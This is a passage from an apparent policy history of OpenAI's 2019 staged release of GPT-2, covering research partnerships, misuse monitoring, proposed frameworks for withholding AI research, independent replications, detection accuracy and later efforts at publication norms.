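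OpenAI's later accounts obscure the change from a partial release to a staged one. In the November edition of their report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI "chose a staged release process", with the February model as its first step. Staff may have had something like this in mind from the beginning, but they did not announce it. The difference matters because a partial release keeps the full model private until somebody decides otherwise, whereas a staged release leads people to expect the next model unless something goes wrong. Anyone who wants to stop a staged release therefore has to justify doing so.

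OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the medium model in May. It judged that the model carried more risk of misuse than the small one, but substantially less than the full one. It also noted that many others could already train something comparable, and that people had found good uses for the small model. Other considerations included the role people play in producing the text and how soon others might publish. OpenAI released about 250,000 samples of generated text for each combination of model and settings, so that researchers without the larger models could still study their output.

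Shevlane describes staged release as a feedback loop in which the laboratory publishes a weaker model, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to decide about releasing a stronger one. But good behaviour by the users of a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one. OpenAI had held back the largest GPT-2 because it wrote coherent text more easily. A spammer who found the small model useless might well have wanted the large one, and nobody could have learned this without studying the large model directly.

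### Partners with access to the larger models

In May OpenAI began sharing the two largest models with outside researchers. By August OpenAI had four partner institutions, each with its own subject:

- Cornell University studied how easily disinformation written by a language model takes people in.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2.
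- The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", inputs designed to bring out a model's biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on specialised material.

Each partner received the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. According to a summary of the agreement published by Solaiman and colleagues, a partner could use the model only for the research named in its agreement, could not pass it to anyone else, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and again at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. Publication required OpenAI's approval, which could be refused only on safety grounds. The agreement heavily limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's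 unlimited.

These are demanding terms for a university. They gave OpenAI a narrow veto over research into the dangers of its own product, and they left almost everyone else without access. Shevlane found that when giving researchers access conflicted with preventing the model's spread, OpenAI chose the latter. Many researchers objected because they thought they were well placed to discover the risks.

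### What OpenAI looked for on forums

OpenAI also looked for misuse of the models it had already released. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and spoke to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier includes people with few skills and little money, some of whom are just curious. The middle tier includes people who can program well enough to build a harmful product, such as a spam generator. The top tier includes highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored groups.

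On the forums, staff looked for people discussing misuse, making plans, writing documentation or sharing code. They treated public talk as an early sign of what people might be developing privately. This is a sensible way to watch the two lower tiers, who often organise on such forums, but it reveals very little about the top tier. OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to fighting top-tier groups, and that governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do so. Instead, it supported outside research, including the work at Middlebury and Cornell. The monitoring found some talk of misuse but hardly any sign of action, which became one of OpenAI's main reasons for releasing the larger models.

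### The August and November releases

By August OpenAI could also point to benefits. Programmers had a tool based on GPT-2 that completed their code. Grammarly, which sells writing software, had published a paper on using the model to correct grammar, and the AI company Hugging Face had built an editor that uses the model to suggest how a text might continue. Solaiman and colleagues took this variety as a reason to expect more benefits from larger models. OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model that month.

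Other evidence favored caution, since readers often believed GPT-2's articles and software could not identify them reliably enough to protect a website. OpenAI wrote that the findings about readers made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It still planned to publish the full model in "a few months", unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It did not say how bad either would have to be.

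When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Readers found the full model's text only marginally more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's, so the extra risk seemed low. Having the weights would help people detect GPT-2's writing. OpenAI also accepted that motivated groups could build such a model without its help. Solaiman and colleagues went further and wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the system and released the smaller versions.

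Other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its staged plan anyway to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay was probably preventing very little misuse, and OpenAI was continuing it largely to set an example. Clark had defended the episode on similar grounds in August, telling MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed.

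Researchers at Middlebury, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause, the type of finding that might have changed the plan. OpenAI reported this in the same November post and released the model. The decision is defensible, since showing that extremists could do this is not evidence that any were doing it. But OpenAI had set no threshold beforehand, so outsiders could not tell whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

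Solaiman and colleagues believed that staged release mainly affected actors in the low and middle tiers.

### Two obstacles

OpenAI got some of the discussion it wanted. In March it hosted a meeting about publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI developers, and in June the two began a joint project on the subject. Staff also spoke about GPT-2 at workshops and in Congress. The joint project was still unpublished in November, when Solaiman and colleagues described two practical problems that any developer trying the same thing would face.

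Sharing a model privately was laborious. OpenAI had to negotiate each partnership separately and in detail, and it concluded that no standard arrangement would suit everybody. It published its template agreement as a starting point for other organisations. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, much as geneticists do with genomic data. Even with less paperwork, though, each additional partner would increase the risk of somebody leaking or stealing the model.

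The other problem was that OpenAI did not know before the February announcement whether, or how soon, another laboratory would release a similar system. By August it had talked to more than five groups that had successfully copied GPT-2, but it still largely could not find out how far attempts to copy the model had got. Laboratories usually keep results private until the paper is ready, and are often bound by confidentiality agreements. OpenAI added that talking to other laboratories meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to contact.

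This second obstacle is more serious because the value of withholding a model depends on what rivals release, which OpenAI did not know when it had to choose. It could not have learned this through better contracts with universities. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories experiment with ways of talking to one another before they publish, which would require competitors to reveal some of their plans.

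### OpenAI's later account of its caution

One of the people involved disputes OpenAI's later account of the decision. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single sudden jump. In that case, it argued, all a developer could do was practise for that moment, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example. OpenAI said that it now expected gradual progress and had therefore adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models, learning from how people use them, and giving society time to adapt.

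Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this. In remarks that Nolan reported, he wrote that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden progress. He said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which foreshadowed iterative deployment, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time.

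The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI wrote about people using an existing model for fake news, spam and impersonation, and none of those concerns depends on how AGI arrives. Clark's remarks in August show that OpenAI also intended to practise for AGI, so the company's later account has some basis. But practising on a series of models suits gradual progress better than a sudden jump. Brundage's description fits the months from May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had announced no further increments.

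He also worried that the new account would be used to justify a burden of proof under which developers would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI had already moved some way towards it in 2019, when it planned to publish the full GPT-2 unless something went wrong.

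## Tests proposed in 2019 for deciding when to withhold

OpenAI meant to publish the full GPT-2 unless problems emerged, but nobody had agreed on which problems would justify withholding it. Between February 2018 and February 2020, researchers proposed several sets of questions for a developer to ask before publishing, and OpenAI's critics and defenders argued over the answers. Nearly all of this work was about deliberate misuse, not the race between developers that had worried Alexander and Bostrom, so a laboratory could answer every question well and still speed up that race.

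### Assessing risk before publication

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the findings a year later. It considered AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It suggested ideas to investigate rather than proposing a rule for publishing.

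One test was pre-publication risk assessment, in which a researcher decides how much to publish by asking what would happen if a capability became widely available. Brundage and colleagues had in mind areas of special concern, such as research on hacking. The researcher might publish a vague description, an outline of the program, or the code and trained model with a tutorial. The less the researcher publishes, the more skill and computing power criminals and colleagues alike need to recreate the result. The report's example was software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud but security researchers would also want for testing defences.

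Another idea was "central access licensing", an early description of hosted access. The provider can limit how fast customers use the system, which makes mass phishing harder, and can forbid misuse in its terms, which gives it a legal remedy. Brundage and colleagues noted that an attacker might still reconstruct a model by sending it many queries, and that honest researchers would lose access to the underlying technique. The provider would also gain power, and some people at the workshop thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI. A third idea was to share dangerous results only among organisations that met security standards and agreed to random inspections.

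Brundage and colleagues asked whether such measures were premature, and whether anyone could predict with high confidence which capabilities people would abuse. They warned laboratories not to cite misuse when their real motive was commercial. They expected developers and regulators to increasingly limit access to powerful AI as the potential for misuse became more obvious. They doubted that restricting code would fully work by itself, because some developers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code.

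### OpenAI's list of factors

Miles Brundage had joined OpenAI by the time it announced GPT-2. When OpenAI released the medium-sized model in May 2019, it published some of the factors it had considered:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much people contribute to producing the text
- how likely other groups were to copy and publish the model, and how soon
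- evidence of how people were using the models, plus experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe
- demonstrations of what was possible, such as the version that wrote product reviews
- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
- the views of experts and of people the release might affect

These are sensible factors to consider, but OpenAI did not say how much each one counted or what answer would have stopped the release, so another laboratory could not have used the list to reach the same decision. Ease of use is especially hard to interpret, since a model that is easier for a novelist to use is also easier for a spammer. OpenAI said it was still uncertain about some of the factors. It promised to share its heuristics for release decisions in August, but in November Solaiman and colleagues still reported difficulty weighing harms against benefits before publication. They saw an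 urgent need for "principled decision-making frameworks".

### More choices than open or closed

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, July 2019) tried to make the argument less polarised by showing how many choices a developer has. Synthetic media are audio, video, images or text that software has generated or altered. The paper separated the choice of what to release from the choices of when and to whom.

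A developer can publish immediately, on a fixed date, or after some outside event, such as another group publishing the same thing. It can also review the decision at regular intervals, such as every two months, or release stronger versions in stages. It can give access to everyone, to applicants it approves one by one, to organisations that have passed an audit, or to an informal circle of trusted researchers. OpenAI's plan from May 2019 combined a staged release with access for approved partners.

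The right choice depends partly on what the research would give an attacker. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguished finished software, which anyone can use, from code, data or models, which help people with some technical skill. Research can also do harm just by drawing attention to an idea, and so can warnings. A public warning about voice cloning may persuade telephone companies to act, but it may also give fraudsters the idea. OpenAI seems to have had this problem with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage after the February announcement had led people on the forums they monitored to discuss misusing the model.

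For a capability to do lasting harm, attackers have to hear about it, turn it into something that works, and find it worth using. Ovadya and Whittlestone gave the example of Face2Face, a method of changing a person's expression in live video. Its inventors had not shared their code, and after three years nobody had made it into an easy-to-use product. By contrast, websites had recently begun to produce convincing synthetic faces for any visitor. The lack of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a single convenient website could bring a capability into wide use. Wide access is also hard to reverse, an effect they called the "access ratchet".

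The researchers who proposed these tests acknowledged that limiting access might fail. Two papers that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, and when progress comes in many small steps, it is hard to tell which step is dangerous. Other researchers may also refuse to limit access to their work. But a delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to build defences.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

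The most systematic test was published slightly too late to guide the release of GPT-2. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse. They left out other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a developer could conclude that publication would harm security and still have good reason to publish.

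Two factors determine how much attackers gain:

1. Whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from other attackers.
2. Whether they can use it. They have to notice and understand the research, and they may need money, equipment or further knowledge. Some defensive research also helps attackers, for instance when a spammer uses a published detector to check which messages will get through.

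Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the research but not to produce it themselves. Who is in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps strong research groups that were close to finding it, code helps weaker groups, and weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

Five factors determine how much defenders gain:

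1. Whether they already know about the danger, or would have found the defensive idea themselves.
2. Whether they can understand and apply the research.
3. How many more people will work on a defence because of the publication.
4. Whether a good defence exists at all.
5. How hard it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it. A website can change its code centrally, but nobody can replace every lock in the world that way.

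All of this matters more when the possible harm is greater.

Shevlane and Dafoe developed the framework partly because people on both sides of the GPT-2 argument were borrowing ideas from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, since the maker can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. In the 1960s, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build a nuclear bomb but would not have helped it build better shelters.

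Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI often resembled the master-key case. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. The defenders are also often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and might well make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They called their analysis preliminary and had not measured any of the factors.

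### The arguments over GPT-2

Jeremy Howard made one of the most careful early cases for release, though he was not sure he agreed with it. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2. The day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated what it would cost to copy the model. He reasoned from its size that training would take 80 graphics chips about a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it with about $20,000 of equipment.

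So withholding would stop small organisations but not a foreign government trying to influence an election, which Howard considered the most likely serious misuse. He thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools, and that many people needed them. But he saw the value of a couple of months' warning. Security researchers dread "zero-day" attacks, which use a flaw before anyone has had time to fix it, and Howard did not want AI researchers to treat such surprises as normal. When asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he said, "Frankly, I don't know".

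Shevlane and Dafoe replied to the part of this argument about governments. They wrote that a developer should consider everyone who might misuse a model, and that most of those people have less money and expertise than a state. Withholding can therefore prevent some harm even if it does not stop the most capable attackers, though it would not have prevented the attack that Howard feared most.

Two essays in The Gradient disagreed about whether public awareness is enough protection. In one, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. A bomb kills people whether or not they know about bombs, but a faked photograph mainly fools people who do not know that photographs can be faked. Zhang argued that Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew about retouching, whereas Photoshop did society little damage because everyone has heard of it. He concluded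 that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to tell everyone what it can do.

Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient that text differs from photographs. People mostly use photographs to support something they have already said in words, so they would lose far more by learning to distrust words. He worried less about individual false articles than about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Companies and governments that had done this before had to pay many writers or post nearly identical messages, which are easy to spot. GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments. Websites could check every user's identity, users could talk only to people they trusted, or everyone could write longer posts, but he disliked what each of these responses would do to the internet.

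Zelikman's argument is the stronger one. A reader who knows that some comments are fake still doesn't know which ones, and Shevlane and Dafoe added that general suspicion can make people distrust true information as well. But Zelikman conceded that somebody would probably publish an equivalent model within months, and that the governments and companies with the most to gain could build their own. He and Zhang disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. Zelikman said he would probably have supported a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem within any particular period.

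Zhang had also argued that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to judging a line of research by its latest model. For example, critics of OpenAI's caution often said that nobody could control GPT-2 well enough to write propaganda with it, but within months other researchers had built models that took a headline or other details as instructions.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. OpenAI had let some journalists use the full model but not academics, and had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment of them. Outsiders could not check the dangers or work on them. The criticism of the evidence was fair, as Clark later more or less admitted. In May, OpenAI began giving its partners the larger models, which met a small part of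 the demand for academic access.

EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means telling a software maker about a flaw, waiting for a fix, and then publishing. GPT-2 had no equivalent of the software maker, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. EFF argued that when nobody can fix a problem, there is no reason to delay telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe also thought the comparison misleading, but they argued that publishing does less good when no fix is possible. Which of them was right depends on how well people adapt once they can study a model, and neither side had much evidence about that.

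### Whether releasing a generator helps detection

Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that writes fake news articles and can also be trained to detect them. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, reported that Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy. It also identified 96% of GPT-2's articles as fake without any training on them. Zellers argued that people defending against fake news needed the best generator because it was also the best detector. He added that keeping Grover private would not stop a serious attacker, because the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train.

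OpenAI's tests suggest that releasing a generator helps research on detection, but less than Zellers suggested. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a model designed for analysing text, and it beat detectors built from versions of GPT-2 of similar size. It recognised the full GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy. Researchers need samples of the generator's text to train such a detector, but a developer can publish these without the weights, as OpenAI did in May. Weights do help researchers imitate an attacker who trains the model further. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%.

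Even 95% accuracy is too low for many purposes. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so only about one flag in six will be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be correct. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

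A weak detector can still be useful against a coordinated campaign. Researchers at Middlebury tested Grover on text from versions of GPT-2 that they had trained on extremist material. It missed most of the fakes but almost never mislabeled human writing. If such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from one group of accounts, investigators have reason to look more closely. Publishing the detector also helps attackers, however, because they can use it to discard the messages it would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that when Grover's team filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

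### The last step, factor by factor

By November 2019, anyone could download the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and OpenAI had to decide whether to release the 1.5-billion-parameter version too. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to that decision.

| Factor | Evidence by November 2019 | Favours | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could get the model anyway | OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had copied GPT-2. Howard put the cost at $50,000 to $100,000 | Release, as far as rich attackers are concerned | Training that few groups could afford |
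| Attackers share tools with one another | Solaiman and colleagues found no clear sharing of malicious code | Withholding, slightly | A copy already circulating among attackers |
| Attackers can use the model | Those discussing misuse on forums showed little technical skill | Release | A simple app for producing text in bulk |
| Extra harm from the larger model | Readers found its text only slightly more credible | Release | A clear jump in average quality |
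| Defenders already know | OpenAI had raised the alarm in February and published samples in May | Neither | A danger that only the full model reveals |
| Defenders can use the model | University researchers could study the weights without paying for training | Release | Hardware costs too high for universities |
| More people work on defence | OpenAI had only four partner institutions | Release | Easy access for vetted researchers |
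| A good defence exists | OpenAI considered 95% detection too low to rely on alone | Withholding, slightly | Detection near 99.9%, even after further training |
| The defence can reach everyone | Large websites can install detectors, but individual readers mostly cannot | Neither | Detectors built into email and browsers |

Shevlane and Dafoe gave no formula for combining the factors, but it makes sense to multiply those on the attackers' side. The added harm is roughly the number of people who could use the larger model only if it were released, times the extra damage each could do with it. The number of people was probably modest, and included those who could run a downloaded model but could not spend $50,000 on training one.

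The second number was small because these people already had the 774-million-parameter model. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the larger model's advantage was mainly in its best samples and was smaller on average. That advantage would help a propagandist who picks the best articles more than a spammer who sends everything the model writes.

The defenders' gain was also small, because they already had warnings, samples and a nearly equivalent model. On security alone, the decision looks close to even, so the ordinary benefits of release, which the framework leaves out, would favour publishing. On this evidence, OpenAI's decision to release the model was reasonable.

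The most contentious input is whether others have published a similar model or soon will. In August, *OpenGPT-2*, by the Brown University master's students Gokaslan and Cohen and their colleagues, offered anyone the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. If this copy counts, OpenAI could prevent almost nothing by withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that a laboratory should not excuse a release on the grounds that others had published something similar or soon would, and should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory makes this excuse, none will hold anything back. But under this rule a developer must also ignore a file that attackers can already download. For GPT-2 the rule makes little difference, because the larger model added so little. For a model much more dangerous than its predecessor, the decision whether to withhold could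 depend entirely on this rule.

The inputs also go out of date quickly. Willison (2026) quoted a calculation that training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019, close to Howard's guess, and about $73 in January 2026, a fall by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the cost would have been about $17,000 a year after the release and $7,000 after two, and withholding would have kept the model from fewer and fewer people.

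### No threshold and no outside judge

None of these tests specified a level of measured capability at which a developer should withhold a model. Ovadya and Whittlestone said the field needed a "release rubric", or guidelines for when to use each option, but they worked out only the options. The closest thing to a threshold was a standard for detectors, which OpenAI estimated needed at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the full model even though its own detector fell short. Researchers at Cornell had measured how credible readers found the text of three of the models, but OpenAI had not said beforehand what score would be too high.

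Setting a threshold for withholding a model would have been difficult. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare two language models' potential for misuse, particularly since users can train them further. They suggested comparing the time and expertise a person needs to produce text of a given quality with and without a model. A developer could have based a threshold on that comparison, but formal capability thresholds came only later.

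There was also no one except the developer to apply the tests. EFF doubted that a single organisation could objectively assess the effects of its own work, and wanted independent researchers to agree on a process first. Zellers was unhappy that his team had made its own rules for sharing the largest Grover model. He proposed that reviewers study a smaller version and vote on whether to release the rest, although a smaller version may not reveal what the larger one can do. Zelikman suggested giving some of the responsibility to the boards that review research on human subjects, and wanted new laws. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted funders to support expert reviewers, because individual researchers may lack the expertise to assess the hazards of their own work.

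In November 2019, none of these arrangements was in place for GPT-2. Outside partners supplied some of the evidence, but OpenAI chose the partners and interpreted their findings. An independent reviewer would have needed access to the unreleased model, which OpenAI was not obliged to give.

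## Whether other developers held back too

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, hoping to gain time for discussion and to set an example. Both aims depended on what other groups did. For about six months, most of them held back too. Then, in late August, two master's students published their own replication of the full model, and by the end of September anyone could download three models of about that size.

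Developers who kept their weights private in later years gained anything from a few months to about two years before somebody published something comparable.

### Seven groups with a large model in 2019

These groups had a large language model, or said they had, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Sizes are numbers of weights.

| Group | Model | Month | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
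| University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Grover-Mega, 1.5 billion | May | Gave it to vetted researchers, then to everyone in September |
| Hugging Face | Chatbot based on GPT-2 | May | Published a demonstration but not the large GPT-2 model |
| Connor Leahy, a student | Attempted copy of GPT-2, 1.5 billion | June | Announced a release, then cancelled it |
| AI21 Labs | HAIM, a text generator | July | Published only a version with 345 million |
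| NVIDIA | GPT-2-style model, 8.3 billion | August | Had not published the weights by September |
| Students at Brown University | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion | August | Published it |
| Salesforce | CTRL, 1.63 billion | September | Published it |

Five of the seven developers withheld their largest model, at least at first. OpenAI said that Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted a staged release like its own. AI21 Labs based its limit on what others had released, describing its published version as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. NVIDIA is weaker evidence, because a company may keep a model private for reasons unrelated to safety.

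Zellers wrote in The Gradient that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired his team's handling of Grover. The team published the smaller models and gave Grover-Mega to researchers who applied. More than 30 research groups had it by July, whereas OpenAI had four partner institutions in August. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, but the team showed that a developer could withhold a model from the public and still share it with most of the people who wanted to study it.

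The team dropped the restriction on 17 September. In the notes to its code, *Grover* (2019), it explained that several months had passed and others had published large models in the meantime. It also thought Grover-Mega was expensive to run and of little use to anyone outside the field. The team changed its decision because it compared the model with what people could by then download, not because it had found the model safer than it had believed in May.

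### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, at first planned to defy OpenAI. In June 2019 he announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had never worked with this kind of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Howard had estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost $50,000 or more, but Google gave Leahy the expensive part for free, about a week on a large cluster of its processors. He got it through a programme for researchers, without a formal application.

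Leahy also published an 11,000-word defence of his plan and asked people to argue with him. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes him at length, he then talked for an hour with Jack Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. They treated him with respect and told him about discussions inside OpenAI he had not known about, but he still intended to publish.

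Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded Leahy to drop his plan, with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed an established norm of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He thought the norm had to cover mistaken concerns too, or people would be afraid to delay a release. Leahy gave up the plan six days after publishing his defence of it, although he still stood by most of what he had written.

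By then he knew that his copy was much weaker than GPT-2, so he gave up little by withholding it. OpenAI had helped him test it, and *Addendum* reports the results as perplexities, which measure roughly how many equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model 43.79. On another the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest. He still kept it private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message. He had already published his code and a model slightly larger than the medium GPT-2, so he withheld only part of his work.

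Some forum commenters attributed Leahy's change of mind to flattering attention from important people. Another thought he should have written to OpenAI privately first, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement. The episode ended well because Leahy gave notice and listened to the replies, and because several busy people made time for him. It would be risky to rely on all of this happening in other cases.

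### The students who published, and Salesforce

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen did publish their copy of GPT-2, which they called OpenGPT-2. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to copy, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had now copied one. They thought an "overwhelming number" of others could do the same, and that large models were the best means of countering machine-written text. Google again supplied the computing power, worth about $50,000. The copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

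They assembled it largely from things that more cautious teams had published. OpenAI's paper described how to collect the training text by following links that Reddit users had voted for. OpenAI had also released the software that splits text into pieces for the model, along with its small models. The training code came from the Grover team, and the students hardly changed its settings. Each of these releases looked harmless, but together they supplied most of what was needed to rebuild a model that OpenAI was still withholding. Gokaslan and colleagues also tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details but failed, so OpenAI missed a chance to learn what they were doing and to make its case.

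Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, also thought the staged release achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but she expected people to remember staged release as an option for later projects.

Salesforce, a business-software company, published CTRL in September and called it the largest language model yet released. Users steer it with codes. For example, if a user enters a made-up link to a CNN story with a chosen date and subject, the model writes a matching article. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. CTRL was easier to control, and Salesforce released every version of it.

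Salesforce considered the risks before it published the model. According to *CTRL* (2019), experts at the Partnership on AI reviewed the model before release, and the team worked through scenarios in which people might misuse it. Salesforce also published a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email the company about how they were using the model. It chose these measures over withholding the model, citing historical evidence that voluntary moratoriums had been inadequate for technologies with many uses. OpenAI had wanted other developers to think harder before publishing, and Salesforce did, but it still published a model slightly larger than the one OpenAI was holding back.

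### Whether withholding provoked the copies

In his 2024 retrospective, Clark wrote that the slow release had spurred people to build and publish models comparable to GPT-2, naming CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

Some of the evidence fits Clark's claim about resentment. The students called their post *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, and *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Leahy's original plan as deliberate defiance. But nobody needs to copy a model they can download, so withholding GPT-2 would have led to more copies even if no one had felt provoked. Gokaslan and colleagues said they made theirs because OpenAI had not released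 its largest model and they wanted others to have one to build on. For Clark's claim to hold, resentment would have to explain copies that ordinary demand does not.

Grover and CTRL are weak evidence that withholding a model leads others to build similar ones. The Grover team wanted a detector for fake news and followed OpenAI's cautious approach, and Salesforce wanted a model that users could steer. Other groups had also reproduced BERT within months, even though Google had published it freely and without warning about its risks.

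Emails or project plans would support the suspicion if they showed that the February announcement prompted a team to start work or to publish. A comparison with models that developers withheld quietly, such as NVIDIA's, could also support it. If those attracted far fewer public copies than GPT-2, after allowing for the cost of training, the announcement probably made a difference. Clark offered no such comparison. Even if he is right about the motive, it doesn't follow that OpenAI should have published the full model in February, because everyone would then have had it six months sooner.

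### Attempts at a shared norm

Developers did not agree on rules within six months, though there was time for a few studies and workshops. The Partnership on AI began a project on publication norms with OpenAI in June 2019, and in May 2020 it held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute thought norms would be difficult to create because people researched, developed and funded AI in different ways. Its suggestions included extra pages in papers and tools to help researchers decide what to publish.

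The project's main product, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, came out in May 2021, about a year after GPT-3. It makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its motivation, its possible consequences and the computing it used, and should routinely discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review possible harms earlier and commend people who identify them. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

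A laboratory could follow all six recommendations and still publish any model it liked. They do not specify when a developer should withhold something, and conferences have no control over whether a company puts its weights online. The Partnership on AI explained that its advice was modest because its meetings had found no consensus. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, others felt responsible but did not know what to do, and those who wanted to limit harm disagreed about how much openness to give up.

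Researchers at Stanford University went further. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a board to review outside researchers' requests for access to foundation models, meaning large models, such as GPT-3, that people adapt to many tasks. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most urgent.
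2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating what access the work requires and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three members of the board review it, including the developer.
4. The board makes a recommendation, and the developer decides.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

They expected norms to develop from many such decisions, as in case law. A developer could overrule the board, but everyone would know. The scheme covered only access for researchers, not public products and services. With it, OpenAI might have avoided separate negotiations over GPT-2 and might have learned more about what other laboratories had. The scheme would not have stopped Salesforce or the students at Brown, because they didn't need anyone's permission.

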